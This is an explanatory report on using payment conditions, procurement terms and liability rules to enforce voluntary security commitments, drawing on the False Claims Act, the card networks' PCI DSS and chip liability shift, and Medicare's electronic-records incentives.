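# Using payment incentives and procurement conditions to enforce voluntary security and safety commitments

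## What payers, buyers and licensors can demand, and what gives them leverage

Payment incentives and procurement conditions are requirements that a payer, a buyer or a licensor attaches to its money, its contracts or its permission. Governments, insurers and companies use them to spread security and safety practices that the law does not demand. Such a practice usually starts as a voluntary goal, which somebody has published but no law or contract yet requires. Examples include a list of cybersecurity measures for hospitals and an AI developer's promise to test its models before release. Once a payer makes the practice a term of payment, an organisation must adopt it to get the money. Some organisations will falsely claim to have done so, and much of the law in this field exists because of them.

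A payer covers the cost of a service for someone else. Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, pays hospitals to treat its members and can lower the rate for a hospital that fails a requirement. Lawyers call such a requirement a condition of payment. A buyer wants goods or services for its own use and can usually choose among bidders, so it can refuse or end a contract. A licensor controls a permission, such as the right to export a chip or accept a brand of payment card. It can hurt a firm by withdrawing that permission, even if it pays the firm nothing.

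A law binds everyone it covers, while a condition binds only those who want what the payer, buyer or licensor has to offer. Export licences come close to being laws in this respect, because where a statute forbids an act without a licence, anyone who wants to perform the act must accept the licensor's terms. Conditions are quicker to impose than laws, since an agency can often write a new term into its next contract without waiting for a legislature. However, the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman (2026) warns in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that rules made this way are scattered across thousands of solicitations and clauses, so outsiders see only fragments of them and find them difficult to challenge.

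Conditions can still have effects well beyond the contracts that contain them. Tillipman gives the example of Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act, which required federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. It placed no duty on the commercial market, but vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into every product than to maintain a separate federal line, and other large customers began to ask for the same paperwork.

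### From a published goal to a penalty

Payers seldom go straight from a voluntary goal to a penalty. More often they use a staged obligation, a requirement that tightens on a stated schedule. Programmes skip or reorder steps, but a full sequence would begin with a subsidy that covers part of the cost of adopting the practice. Next, the supplier (a hospital, contractor or licence holder) must report what it has done, and at first it is penalised only for failing to report, not for reporting poor results. Reporting costs the payer little and shows how many suppliers would fail if the practice became compulsory.

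A buyer can then make the practice a discriminator, which a bidder does not formally need but which improves its rating or lowers the risk that the buyer sees in the bid. A floor is a stricter, pass-or-fail requirement that a bidder must meet to win. Tillipman thinks the discriminator is often more powerful in the early stages, because firms change their behaviour before anyone has announced a mandate, and she adds that "today's discriminator can become tomorrow's floor." The argument depends on competition, because bidders adopt the practice for fear of losing to a better-rated rival. A sole supplier has no rival to fear, so only a floor or a penalty will make it adopt the practice.

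The last step is the penalty, which can be a lower payment, a terminated contract or a fine. The US health department's 2024 plan for hospitals was to end with this step. The size of the penalty matters, and so does whether it rises with the severity of the violation. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, describe marginal deterrence, in which heavier sanctions for worse violations give people a reason to choose the lesser one. A pass-or-fail floor doesn't provide this incentive, because a supplier that expects to fail on one control gains nothing by putting the others in place.

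In the United States, a condition can enter federal contracts by several routes, which Tillipman ranks by formality. Congress can write a purchasing standard into statute, as it did with Section 508. A president can issue an executive order, which the budget office and the procurement regulators then translate into contract clauses. Or a single agency can include the condition in its evaluation criteria for one purchase, without a general rule. The security regimes for cloud services and defence contractors both began as executive policy and became more formal later.

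### Proof, subcontractors and false claims

Each of these steps after the subsidy relies on the payer knowing what the supplier has done. The cheapest way to find out is to ask for an attestation, the supplier's own signed statement that it meets a requirement. A payer can instead require a third-party assessment, which is a check by an accredited outside body. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) uses the US Defense Department's experience with cybersecurity as a case study and reports the department's estimates that self-assessment costs a company about $14,300 a year, against $37,000 for outside assessment and certification. Neither figure includes the cost of the security measures themselves.

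The extra $22,700 buys much more reliable information about compliance, judging by a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers that Schoemaker cites. Seventy per cent claimed compliance based on a self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. The survey doesn't show whether suppliers lied or misunderstood the requirements, but the difference hardly matters to a buyer that relies on attestations.

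A supplier may also subcontract part of the work, so buyers use a flow-down, a term that the supplier must pass on to its subcontractors. Tillipman points out that even without a flow-down, a main contractor that vouches for the whole supply chain has reason to demand the same promises from the firms below it. Subcontractors will face the government's terms even if they never sign a government contract.

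Signing a false attestation is dangerous because of the False Claims Act, the US law that penalises those who knowingly make false claims for federal money. Congress passed it in 1863 because it was concerned that suppliers were defrauding the Union Army. According to the Justice Department's primer *The False Claims Act* (2011), the original Act set liability at double the government's damages plus $2,000 for each false claim, and Congress raised double damages to triple in 1986. The penalty per claim is adjusted for inflation and now ranges from $14,308 to $28,619, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026).

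Several details in the text of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* (2020), suit it to enforcing contract conditions:

- "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as actual knowledge, and the government need not prove an intent to defraud. A manager who signs without checking can be liable.
- A "claim" includes a bill that a subcontractor sends to a main contractor, where federal money pays for the work.
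- A supplier that reports its own violation within 30 days of learning of it, cooperates fully and does so before any case has begun may owe double damages instead of triple.
- A private person may sue in the government's name. The complaint stays under seal for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to take over the case.

Much of the detection comes from private whistleblower suits. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that a record 1,297 were filed that year and that a successful whistleblower typically receives between 15% and 30% of the recovery. An employee who knows that a company's attestation is false therefore has a financial reason to report it.

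The same year's Justice Department fact sheet, *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments*, includes cybersecurity cases. Health Net Federal Services, which ran health benefits for military families, and its parent company agreed to pay $11.2 million over allegations that Health Net had falsely certified compliance with the security terms of its contract. The government alleged that Health Net had ignored warnings from outside auditors and its own audit department. No court ruled on the allegations because the case was settled. The department counted nine cybersecurity settlements that year, worth just over $52 million together, or less than 1% of the $6.8 billion total, most of which came from health care.

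The Act punishes false claims, not weak security as such. A supplier that openly admits to missing a requirement may lose the contract, but it has not deceived anyone. The Act applies whatever the requirement is about. In April 2026 a technology company paid about $17.1 million to settle allegations that it had breached anti-discrimination terms in its federal contracts. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) records this as the first settlement of its kind. An administration can use the Act to help enforce almost any term it chooses to write into its contracts.

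### When a supplier complies

The economic theory of enforcement offers a simple way to predict whether a condition will work. Its modern form goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, which treats an offender as an ordinary decision-maker: a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a supplier under a condition, the rule becomes:

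*comply if C − G < p × L*

Here *C* is the cost of complying, *G* is any grant that the supplier receives only if it complies, *p* is the chance that the payer catches a violation, and *L* is what the supplier then loses.

Suppose a supplier earns $2 million from a contract and would lose all of it if the buyer caught it not complying. Compliance costs $300,000. The buyer relies on attestations and catches one violator in twenty.

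| Arrangement | Net cost of complying | Expected loss from not complying | Supplier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation, 5% detection | $300,000 | $100,000 | Does not comply |
| Attestation, with a $250,000 grant | $50,000 | $100,000 | Complies |
| Third-party assessment, 90% detection | $300,000 | $1,800,000 | Complies |

The grant and the assessment both reverse the supplier's choice, and their costs differ. Any grant above $200,000 would be enough, as would any detection rate above 15%. But the grant has to be tied to compliance, so compliance must still be proved. A supplier that can collect $250,000 on a false attestation has a second reason to lie.

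A third option is to increase the loss a supplier faces if caught. Polinsky and Shavell explain why this appeals to governments. Detection costs money and a fine is only a transfer, so a state can save resources by catching fewer violators and fining each of them more. A buyer that relies on the contract alone cannot do this, because it cannot withhold more than the contract is worth. The False Claims Act removes that limit by allowing triple damages and penalties on false invoices. If a court put the government's damages at the full $2 million contract price, triple damages would come to $6 million. At 5% detection, the expected loss would be $300,000, equal to the cost of compliance. Penalties on twelve monthly invoices would add about $9,000 to $17,000 to the expected loss, making it slightly more than the cost of compliance. But a supplier that had delivered working goods would dispute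 that the whole price was damage, and with a smaller figure the expected loss would again fall below the cost of compliance.

Polinsky and Shavell also argue that, to make a violator bear the full harm it causes, the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. A multiple of three is therefore right if the government catches one violator in three, but if it catches one in twenty, the multiple would have to be twenty. The real detection rate may be even lower. Schoemaker puts the number of companies under the Defense Department's security rules at over 80,000, while there were nine cybersecurity settlements across the whole government in 2025. The comparison is rough, because settlements are not the only way to catch a violator and cases take years, but it suggests that before outside assessment a supplier had little to fear from a false attestation.

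Assessors' mistakes weaken the incentive to comply, whether they pass a supplier that should fail or fail one that complied. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the two error rates add up. If the assessor in the example got 10% of each group wrong, the gain from complying would shrink by a fifth, from $1.8 million to $1.44 million. That is still ample, but with a small contract the reduced gain might not be enough.

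The rule assumes a supplier that is indifferent to risk, but a small firm with one big contract may comply at much lower odds of detection than the rule implies. It also omits the supplier's own gains from complying, such as fewer break-ins. And it gives the same weight to probability and severity, although Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to a change in the chance of punishment than to a change in its size. He adds that none of the prominent theories of his day explained this. If the observation holds for companies, a payer should spend on assessment before increasing penalties.

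### What leverage depends on

Leverage is what the supplier would lose if the other side withheld its money, contract or permission, weighted by how credible the threat is. The most obvious factor is the share of the supplier's income at stake. Suppose the example contract yielded $200,000 instead of $2 million. Even if violations were certain to be detected, the supplier would give up the contract rather than spend $300,000 on compliance to keep it. Better inspection would not change that, but a $250,000 grant from the payer would reduce the supplier's compliance cost to $50,000 and make the contract worth having. Payers that deal with many small or poor suppliers therefore have a practical reason to begin with subsidies, apart from fairness.

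A buyer has more leverage when it has many other bidders and the supplier has few other customers. According to Tillipman, federal suppliers lobby, protest and litigate over terms but rarely walk away from such a large customer. If so, how much of the original requirement survives these disputes is a better measure of a buyer's leverage than how many suppliers leave. Mistaken findings weaken that leverage. Polinsky and Shavell note that the risk of wrongful punishment drives people out of useful activity altogether, and a buyer known for erratic assessments may find fewer firms willing to bid.

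Verification depends partly on money and partly on how the requirement is worded. An assessor can establish in an afternoon whether staff need a second factor to log in. Two competent assessors may disagree about whether a company manages its risks "appropriately", so a requirement worded that way leads to more false passes and more false failures. The buyer may also lack the skill to judge. Tillipman doubts that ordinary purchasing teams could evaluate an advanced AI model from scratch, so she expects them to rely on a central testing body, as agencies already do for cloud security. A payer that makes precautions a condition can still act on a missing control before a breach occurs. Polinsky and Shavell show that sanctions on the risky act can be smaller than sanctions on the resulting damage and deter just as well.

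A payer may be unwilling to carry out its threat if doing so would hurt its own interests. A health programme that cuts off the only hospital in a county harms its own patients, and an army that cancels its only source of a spare part grounds its own aircraft. Suppliers know this, so the *p* in the rule is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the payer then acts. If the invented supplier is back on its $2 million contract, under an assessor who catches 90% of violators, but the buyer acts on only one finding in ten, the expected loss falls to $180,000 and the supplier stops complying. The buyer would have to act on at least one finding in six to restore the incentive.

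Under American law, a buyer that keeps paying suppliers it knows to be in breach also weakens its own case against the next one. In *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a provider accused of billing for care by staff whom it had not properly supervised. The Court held that a bill can be false if it makes specific statements about a service but omits that the provider broke a material requirement. The government can't make a requirement material just by calling it so. In the passage that Holland & Knight quotes in *Supreme Court* (2016), the Court wrote that "what matters is not the label the Government attaches to a requirement"; the test is whether the defendant knew that the requirement was material to the decision to pay. Mann (2016), in *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud*, reads the decision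 as requiring a failure over which the government would in fact have withheld payment, not just one over which it had the right to. Manatt's *False Claims Act*, another law firm's summary, notes the Court's remark that paying a claim in full, with actual knowledge of the violation, is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

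## Card networks and merchants: security rules set by private contract, 2001–2020

In 2001 the payment card networks began to impose security rules on merchants by private contract, with no statute behind them. A network such as Visa or Mastercard sits between two kinds of bank. The issuer gives the customer a card, and the acquirer signs up the merchant and collects the money when the customer pays. The network has contracts with the banks, and the acquirer has a contract with the merchant, so the network imposes its rules through a flow-down, a requirement that the acquirer must include in the merchant's contract. A merchant could refuse only by no longer accepting cards. Few could realistically do that, because cards accounted for more than two-thirds of purchases, according to Verizon (2015), a telecoms company that also sells payment security assessments.

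### One standard and several enforcers

Visa announced its Cardholder Information Security Program in 1999 and put it into effect in 2001. Mastercard, American Express and Discover followed with their own programmes, according to the payment processor Worldpay, and merchants that accepted several brands struggled to satisfy them all. Visa and Mastercard then aligned their rules, producing Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2004). Its 12 requirements include installing a firewall, replacing suppliers' default passwords, and encrypting card data sent over public networks.

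In September 2006 the PCI Security Standards Council, a new body founded by five card companies, took over the standard. Visa kept enforcing it for its own cards, according to Visa's *Security Standards*. Merchants therefore had a single list of requirements to follow, but each network still decided what proof of compliance to require and how to respond to violations.

The duty to comply did not depend on a merchant's size. Fuel Oil News' *Credit Card Data Security*, an article for heating-oil dealers, said that Visa's rules applied however few transactions they processed. The proof required varies by level, which the networks assign mainly by the number of card transactions a merchant handles in a year. At the top level, an outside assessor accredited by the Council tests the controls every year and writes a report. Smaller merchants usually fill in and sign a self-assessment questionnaire.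 This puts the expensive checks where most of the card numbers are, but it leaves most shops on self-attestation, which proved very unreliable among defence suppliers.

Fines pass through the same chain of contracts as the rules. A network has no contract with the merchant, so it fines the acquirer, which recovers the money under its own agreement with the merchant. Because the acquirer pays first and bears the loss if the merchant goes bankrupt, it has a reason to check on its customers. But a merchant that lies on its questionnaire deceives a bank rather than the government, so the networks cannot rely on the False Claims Act.

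### Compliance between audits

Verizon has published the longest series on how well firms keep to the standard. It uses interim assessments, which outside assessors carry out some months before the final annual one. Nearly all the firms had passed a previous annual validation, so the interim check shows whether they kept their controls in place afterwards. Early results were poor. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) reported that 11.1% of firms were fully compliant in 2013, up 3.6 percentage points on the year before. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives the later figures:

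| Year | Firms with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In 2023 only one firm in seven passed in full, yet the average firm had more than 95% of its controls in place. The two columns differ so much because the standard is pass-or-fail, and a firm with one lapse counts the same as a firm with fifty. The 2020 data show roughly how far short the failing firms fell. Verizon's *State of compliance*, which sets out the method, reports 173 assessments that year covering 77,504 controls, or about 450 each. Seventy-five firms passed and 98 failed. If the 4.0% average shortfall covers all 173, the firms that failed were missing about 7% of their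 controls, or some 30 each.

The trend is less reliable than the general level. Verizon says it doesn't know what fraction of the world's assessments it sees, and it doesn't claim that its sample is representative. The apparent recovery in 2020 coincided with a rise in the Asia-Pacific share of the sample from 9.3% to 23.0%. Later samples look small. In 2023 the lowest nonzero share Verizon reports for any of the 12 requirements is 1.6%, which would be one firm in a sample of about 63. Verizon attributes part of that year's fall to the work of moving to a new version of the standard. It also sells assessments and advice, so it gains when firms worry about compliance.

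Even with those reservations, Verizon's series suggests that an annual audit leads some organisations to attend to their controls only near the end of the cycle, in time for a clean result. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018), the Council's chief technology officer was asked about falling compliance. He replied that the Council plays no part in enforcement and that the standard protects data when firms maintain compliance.

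It is harder to establish whether compliance reduces breaches. Verizon reported in 2017 that no organisation whose card data breach it had investigated was fully compliant at the time. This does not settle the question, because about half of all the firms assessed were not fully compliant either, and investigators who arrive after a breach look hard for the control that failed. A fair test would compare breach rates at compliant and non-compliant firms of similar size.

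### The liability shift of October 2015

The networks used a different method against counterfeit cards. A magnetic stripe holds the same data every time, so a thief who copies it has a working card. A chip produces a new code for each transaction, which makes a copy useless at a chip terminal. In 2011 the United States was the only country that had not committed to making merchants without chip terminals liable for counterfeit fraud, according to Visa (2011), which announced a plan in stages:

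- From October 2012, a merchant could skip its yearly proof of PCI DSS compliance if at least 75% of its Visa transactions came from chip terminals. It still had to comply with the standard.
- By April 2013, the firms that process payments for acquirers had to be able to handle chip transactions. Visa's Eduardo Perez told American Banker that this was the only mandatory part.
- From October 2015, a merchant's acquirer could become liable for counterfeit fraud if the merchant had no chip terminal. The plan gave fuel pumps until October 2017.

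Other networks adopted the same date. The U.S. Payments Forum's *EMV Fraud Liability Shift* (2017) states that the new rule applied when a thief copied the data from a chip card onto a magnetic stripe and swiped the copy at a terminal that could not read chips. The rule did not cover online purchases. According to The Green Sheet, a payments trade publication, the loss stayed with the issuer if the two sides had equal technology.

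| Genuine card | Merchant's terminal | Who bears the counterfeit loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Chip | Issuer |
| Chip | Stripe only | Acquirer, which can pass it to the merchant |
| Chip | Chip | Issuer |

Visa described the change as moving liability to whichever party had not adopted chip technology. The change was less even-handed than that description suggests, because issuers already absorbed most of these losses and only the third row of the table was new. Issuers could now shed the cost by sending out chip cards, while merchants took on a cost that grew with every chip card in circulation and that they could avoid only by buying terminals. The U.S. Treasury's *Navigating the EMV Liability Shift*, a guide for merchants hosted by the government's payments office, warned that merchants themselves might have to pay, although Visa's announcement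 had named only the acquirer.

### What happened to fraud

The number of US merchant locations that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million, about 80% of storefronts, in June 2019 (Visa 2019). Visa also reported that between the quarter ending in September 2015 and the quarter ending in March 2019, the dollar value of counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at merchants that had upgraded to chip terminals and by 62% across all US merchants.

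Visa had promoted the change and produced these figures from its own data. The 62% figure is a better measure of what the policy achieved than the 87%, because it also counts fraud at shops that still swipe cards, where thieves can take forged cards instead. NACS's *Chip Cards Reduce Fraud for Some Retailers*, from the convenience store trade association, reports an early Visa comparison that suggests such a shift. In late 2015, fraud dropped at five retailers with chip terminals and rose by 11.4% at five without them, though ten retailers are too few to prove much.

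Neither figure covers fraud by thieves who moved online. The best source on that is the Federal Reserve, which surveyed the card networks and had no stake in defending the chip programme. In *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) found that counterfeit fraud fell from $3.05 billion in 2015 to $2.62 billion in 2016. In-person card fraud as a whole fell by $0.77 billion, while remote fraud, most of it online, rose by $1.17 billion. The overall fraud rate barely fell, from 13.55 to 13.46 cents per $100 spent.

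Some of the increase in remote fraud after chip cards arrived would probably have happened without them, because remote fraud rates were already rising between 2012 and 2015, before most Americans had chip cards. Gerdes and colleagues also warn against inferring much from two years of data. But the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, which covers debit cards from large issuers, later reported that fraud shifted to remote payments after the arrival of chip cards. Remote payments accounted for 54.3% of fraud losses in 2023 and counterfeit cards for 17.5%. The chip probably did what its designers intended, but total fraud losses still grew from about $7.80 per $10,000 spent in 2011 to $17.63 in 2023.

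### Paying for the outcome or following the list

PCI DSS requires merchants to follow a list of practices whether or not anything goes wrong. Under the liability shift, a merchant without a chip terminal paid only when fraud occurred, and the penalty automatically matched the loss. Enforcement was cheap because it didn't require an assessor. When a cardholder disputed a charge, the issuer sought its money back, and the transaction record showed whether the terminal had read a chip.

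Liability also lets merchants with little fraud delay upgrading. Suppose new terminals cost a shop $2,000. An electronics shop that loses $20,000 a year to counterfeit cards would recover that in about five weeks, while a café that loses $100 a year would need 20 years. A mandate would make both pay at once. The café's losses may rise, though, because thieves look for new targets as other shops upgrade.

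If thieves steal card numbers from the café's computer and spend them at the electronics shop, the café loses nothing under the liability shift, so it has no reason to protect the data. Investigators may be able to trace the theft to the café, but that takes work, and a small café could not pay for a large breach. A list of required practices binds the café without anyone having to trace the theft.

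Liability also works better when the party that bears it can buy an effective safeguard. In the Federal Reserve's 2023 data, merchants bore 65.1% of remote debit fraud losses, a larger share than for other kinds of fraud, yet remote fraud was still the largest category. A shop could end most of its counterfeit liability by installing a chip terminal, but online sellers had no single device that did as much.

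In practice the networks combined liability for outcomes with incentives for specific practices. The amount owed depended on the losses from counterfeit cards, but who paid depended on whether the merchant had a chip terminal. A merchant that had one was not liable even if a counterfeit got through. To get chips into use faster, Visa also waived yearly proof of PCI DSS compliance for merchants that installed the terminals, accepting that it would know less about how they protected data.

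Merchants objected to the cost and the timetable. The Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* argues that merchants already pay for fraud in advance through the fees on each card purchase. It cites Federal Reserve figures showing that the merchants' share of debit fraud losses rose from 38.3% in 2011 to 49.9% in 2023, while the issuers' share fell from 59.8% to 28.3%. The complaint about fees has some basis, since US rules let a large debit issuer collect an extra cent per transaction if it meets fraud-prevention standards. But the Fed attributes much of the rise in the merchants' share to the growth of online shopping, where merchants have long borne most of the loss, so the liability shift can't be the main explanation.

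Visa argued in 2011 that a chip card read by a chip terminal helps to protect everyone in the payment chain. When merchant groups reportedly asked for more time in 2015, Visa kept the October date for the liability shift and said it had published its plan four years earlier, according to FinTech Futures' *Visa Sticking to October EMV Liability Shift* (2015). After the shift took effect, Visa limited the number of counterfeit transactions that issuers could charge back to merchants, which reduced costs for late adopters but left the rule in place.

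PCI DSS needs revision as criminals change their methods, and Verizon (2024) counts 11 updates in 21 years. Version 4.0 deals with thieves who alter a payment page's code to record card numbers as customers type them. Merchants must list every script on the page, justify it and confirm that someone has authorised it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *The Verizon 2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). Version 4.0.1, a light revision, became the only active version at the end of 2024. The transition period for the new requirements ended on 31 March 2025.

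## Medicare's electronic records programme: bonuses first, penalties later, from 2009

The US government first paid hospitals and doctors to replace paper charts with electronic records, whereas the card networks had left merchants to buy their own chip terminals. It later penalised those that had not switched. Congress authorised the bonuses and the penalties in the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which became law in February 2009 as part of the economic stimulus package. The original bonuses have ended, but hospitals that do not meet the programme's requirements still lose money.

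To earn the bonus, a hospital or doctor had to make "meaningful use" of a certified record system. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, pays the providers and decides whether they qualify. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), also part of the health department, sets the criteria for certifying software. HITECH therefore also influenced software companies, although Medicare does not pay them.

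### Bonuses that rewarded an early start

The payment schedule for doctors appears in *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog. The bonus was 75% of a doctor's allowed Medicare charges for the year, up to a cap. For those who started early, the cap was $18,000 in the first year and fell each year. A doctor who first qualified in 2011 could collect up to $43,720 over five years. The maximum was almost the same for a 2012 start, but fell to $38,220 for 2013 and $23,520 for 2014. A doctor who waited until 2015 got no bonus and faced lower Medicare fees.

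According to *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations*, 98% of US hospitals took part in the programme and received $21.8 billion in bonuses, while 60% of eligible office-based providers received $16.2 billion.

CMS made the requirements harder in three stages. According to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*, stage 1 covered the recording and reporting of clinical information, while stage 2 added required functions and encouraged doctors to use the information to improve care. Stage 3 was to raise the standard again. In stage 1, doctors had to meet all 15 core measures and any 5 of 10 optional ones, according to the inspector general's audit. Some measures set a threshold, such as sending more than 40% of permissible prescriptions electronically. Others required a single action, such as testing once whether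 the system could exchange clinical information. Doctors had to meet the measures for 90 consecutive days in the first year and for the full calendar year after that.

These measures were easy to count, which made them practical as terms of payment, but a provider could meet a threshold for entering data without using the data to improve treatment. Critics called the result a "check the box" programme, and *The digital divide* cites research finding that it did little to spread more advanced functions, such as exchanging records between hospitals.

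### A penalty tied to hospital inflation

Each year Medicare raises its hospital rates by an amount called the market basket increase, which reflects growth in hospitals' input costs. The HITECH penalty takes away a quarter of that increase in fiscal 2015, half in fiscal 2016, and three quarters from fiscal 2017 onwards, according to HealthExec's *CMS announces payment adjustments for EHR Incentive Program in FY2017*. The penalty applies only to the yearly increase, so HealthExec's description of it as a cut to hospitals' payments makes it sound more severe than it is.

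Each penalty depended on what a hospital had reported two years earlier, so a hospital had to qualify in 2013 to avoid the first cut in fiscal 2015. Hospitals could ask for a hardship exemption if, for example, they lacked broadband. These exemptions let CMS keep the threat of penalties in general without punishing hospitals that had no practical way to comply.

The penalty is still in force. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) sets a rate increase of 2.3%. That is a market basket increase of 3.2% less 0.9 points for productivity. A hospital gets all of it only if it is a meaningful user and also reports data on the quality of its care. Failing to report costs a quarter of the market basket increase, and failing to be a meaningful user costs three quarters. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) gives the four resulting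 rates:

| Reports quality data | Meaningful user | Amount lost | Change in Medicare rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None | +2.3% |
| No | Yes | 0.8 points | +1.5% |
| Yes | No | 2.4 points | −0.1% |
| No | No | 3.2 points | −0.9% |

The rate can fall below zero because CMS calculates the penalty on the full 3.2% and then subtracts the productivity adjustment as well.

Losing 2.4 points would cost a hospital about $1.2 million in a year if it would otherwise earn $50 million at Medicare's standard inpatient rates. That is close to the average hospital bonus payment of about $1.3 million in a later audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General. The penalty can recur every year, while each hospital received bonuses for only a few years.

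This design has two weaknesses as an incentive. It is pass-or-fail, so a hospital that narrowly misses the standard loses as much as one that ignores it. The penalty also shrinks when inflation falls, even though compliance matters just as much. McDermott's *FY 2026 IPPS Final Rule Summary* gives a market basket increase of 3.3% for fiscal 2026, which made the penalty about 2.5 percentage points. If hospital costs rose by only 2%, the penalty would be 1.5 points.

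Doctors faced a different penalty, a percentage cut in their Medicare fees. The Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) set their pay at 98% of the normal fee schedule in 2016 and 97% in 2017. It allowed another one-point cut in 2018 if fewer than 75% of eligible professionals were meaningful users. A 3% cut would have equalled the $18,000 first-year bonus only for a doctor who earned $600,000 a year in Medicare fees. For a practice with few Medicare patients, the penalty was small compared with the cost and trouble of a new system. A 2015 law merged the doctors' programme into a broader system of merit-based payments. The hospital programme continues as the Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program.

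### How much the money changed

Adoption of electronic records rose quickly after the law passed, from 9.4% of nonfederal hospitals in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. The starting point depends heavily on what counts as an electronic record. *Investment subsidies and the adoption of electronic medical records in hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2015) found that 48% of independent hospitals had one in 2008 and 77% had one by 2011. Many hospitals might have bought systems anyway as software improved, so the rise alone doesn't show what the payments achieved.

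Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) tried to isolate the incentives' effect by comparing short-term acute care hospitals, the only ones that could earn the bonuses, with other kinds of hospitals before the programme (2008 to 2010) and after it began (2011 to 2015). The sample had 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals (University of Michigan, *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*, 2017). The data came from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. A hospital counted as having a "basic" record if it reported ten functions, such as medication lists and nursing assessments, working in at least one clinical unit (Healthcare Innovation, *Health Affairs*, 2017).

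| | Yearly rise in adoption, 2008–10 | Yearly rise in adoption, 2011–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points |

Annual growth in adoption rose by about 11 percentage points among eligible hospitals and by about 3 among the rest. Adler-Milstein and Jha attribute the difference, 7.9 points a year, to HITECH. Over five years that comes to nearly 40 points, or roughly half of the total rise in hospital adoption.

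The estimate relies on the assumption that, without the law, adoption would have sped up equally in both groups. This may not hold, because eligible hospitals were already adopting records faster before the bonuses began, and the spread of a new technology often accelerates once early users have tried it. If their adoption was about to accelerate anyway, the estimate overstates HITECH's effect. The estimate could also be too low, because the programme enlarged the market for record software, and ineligible hospitals may have benefited from better products. The survey also relied on hospitals' own answers, and a hospital could count as an adopter with the ten functions working in a single unit.

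A bigger limitation for anyone copying the programme is that the study can't separate the effect of the bonuses from that of the threatened penalties. Hospitals knew from 2009 that penalties would follow, and the period after 2011 includes the reporting years that determined the first penalties. The results support using subsidies followed by penalties, but they don't show that either would have worked alone.

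They also do not show that the programme was good value. If the estimate is right, about 1,700 of the 4,268 eligible hospitals had electronic records by 2015 because of HITECH. Dividing the roughly $21 billion in hospital bonuses by that number gives about $12 million for each additional hospital. The figure is high partly because Medicare also paid hospitals that would have bought systems anyway, and it leaves out any improvement the money made in how hospitals used existing systems. Adler-Milstein told the university that the spending might not yet feel like money well spent, but that she expected it to within a decade.

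The effect varied by type of hospital. In an interview for Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, Adler-Milstein said that the law had an especially strong effect on for-profit hospitals, which had lacked a financial reason to invest. She also regretted that Congress had excluded some hospitals, which then fell behind. *Pre-pandemic assessment* reports that in 2019, 95% of hospitals with at least 400 beds had a basic record, against 73% of those with fewer than 100. For-profit hospitals still had the lowest rate of any ownership type, at 60%, despite the strong effect she described.

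Doctors took up electronic records more slowly than hospitals. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* reports that use rose by 87 percentage points among hospitals and 61 among office-based physicians between 2008 and 2021, though the definition changed in 2014. Adler-Milstein and Jha suggest that hospitals have staff who can understand and respond to a complicated incentive scheme, while doctors' practices often don't. They add that hospital software was more mature than software for practices when the law passed. A payer that wants to reach small suppliers may therefore need simple rules and usable products as well as money.

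### Doctors who could not prove they had qualified

Adoption figures don't show whether bonus recipients had met the programme's requirements. Doctors claimed the money by entering their own results on a CMS website, and CMS checked little of the supporting paperwork. The inspector general's 2017 audit took a random sample of 100 of the 250,470 doctors and other professionals whom Medicare had paid between May 2011 and June 2014. Fourteen had not met the requirements. The auditors estimated that Medicare had wrongly paid $729 million, about 12% of the $6.1 billion total.

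Twelve of the 14 doctors who failed could not produce documents to support what they had attested. Another reported on 90 days of patient visits when the rules required a full year. The last saw fewer than 20% of his patients at a location with a certified system, when the minimum was 50%. Some of the 12 may have done the work and lost the paperwork, although the rules required them to keep it for six years. With 14 failures in a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%.

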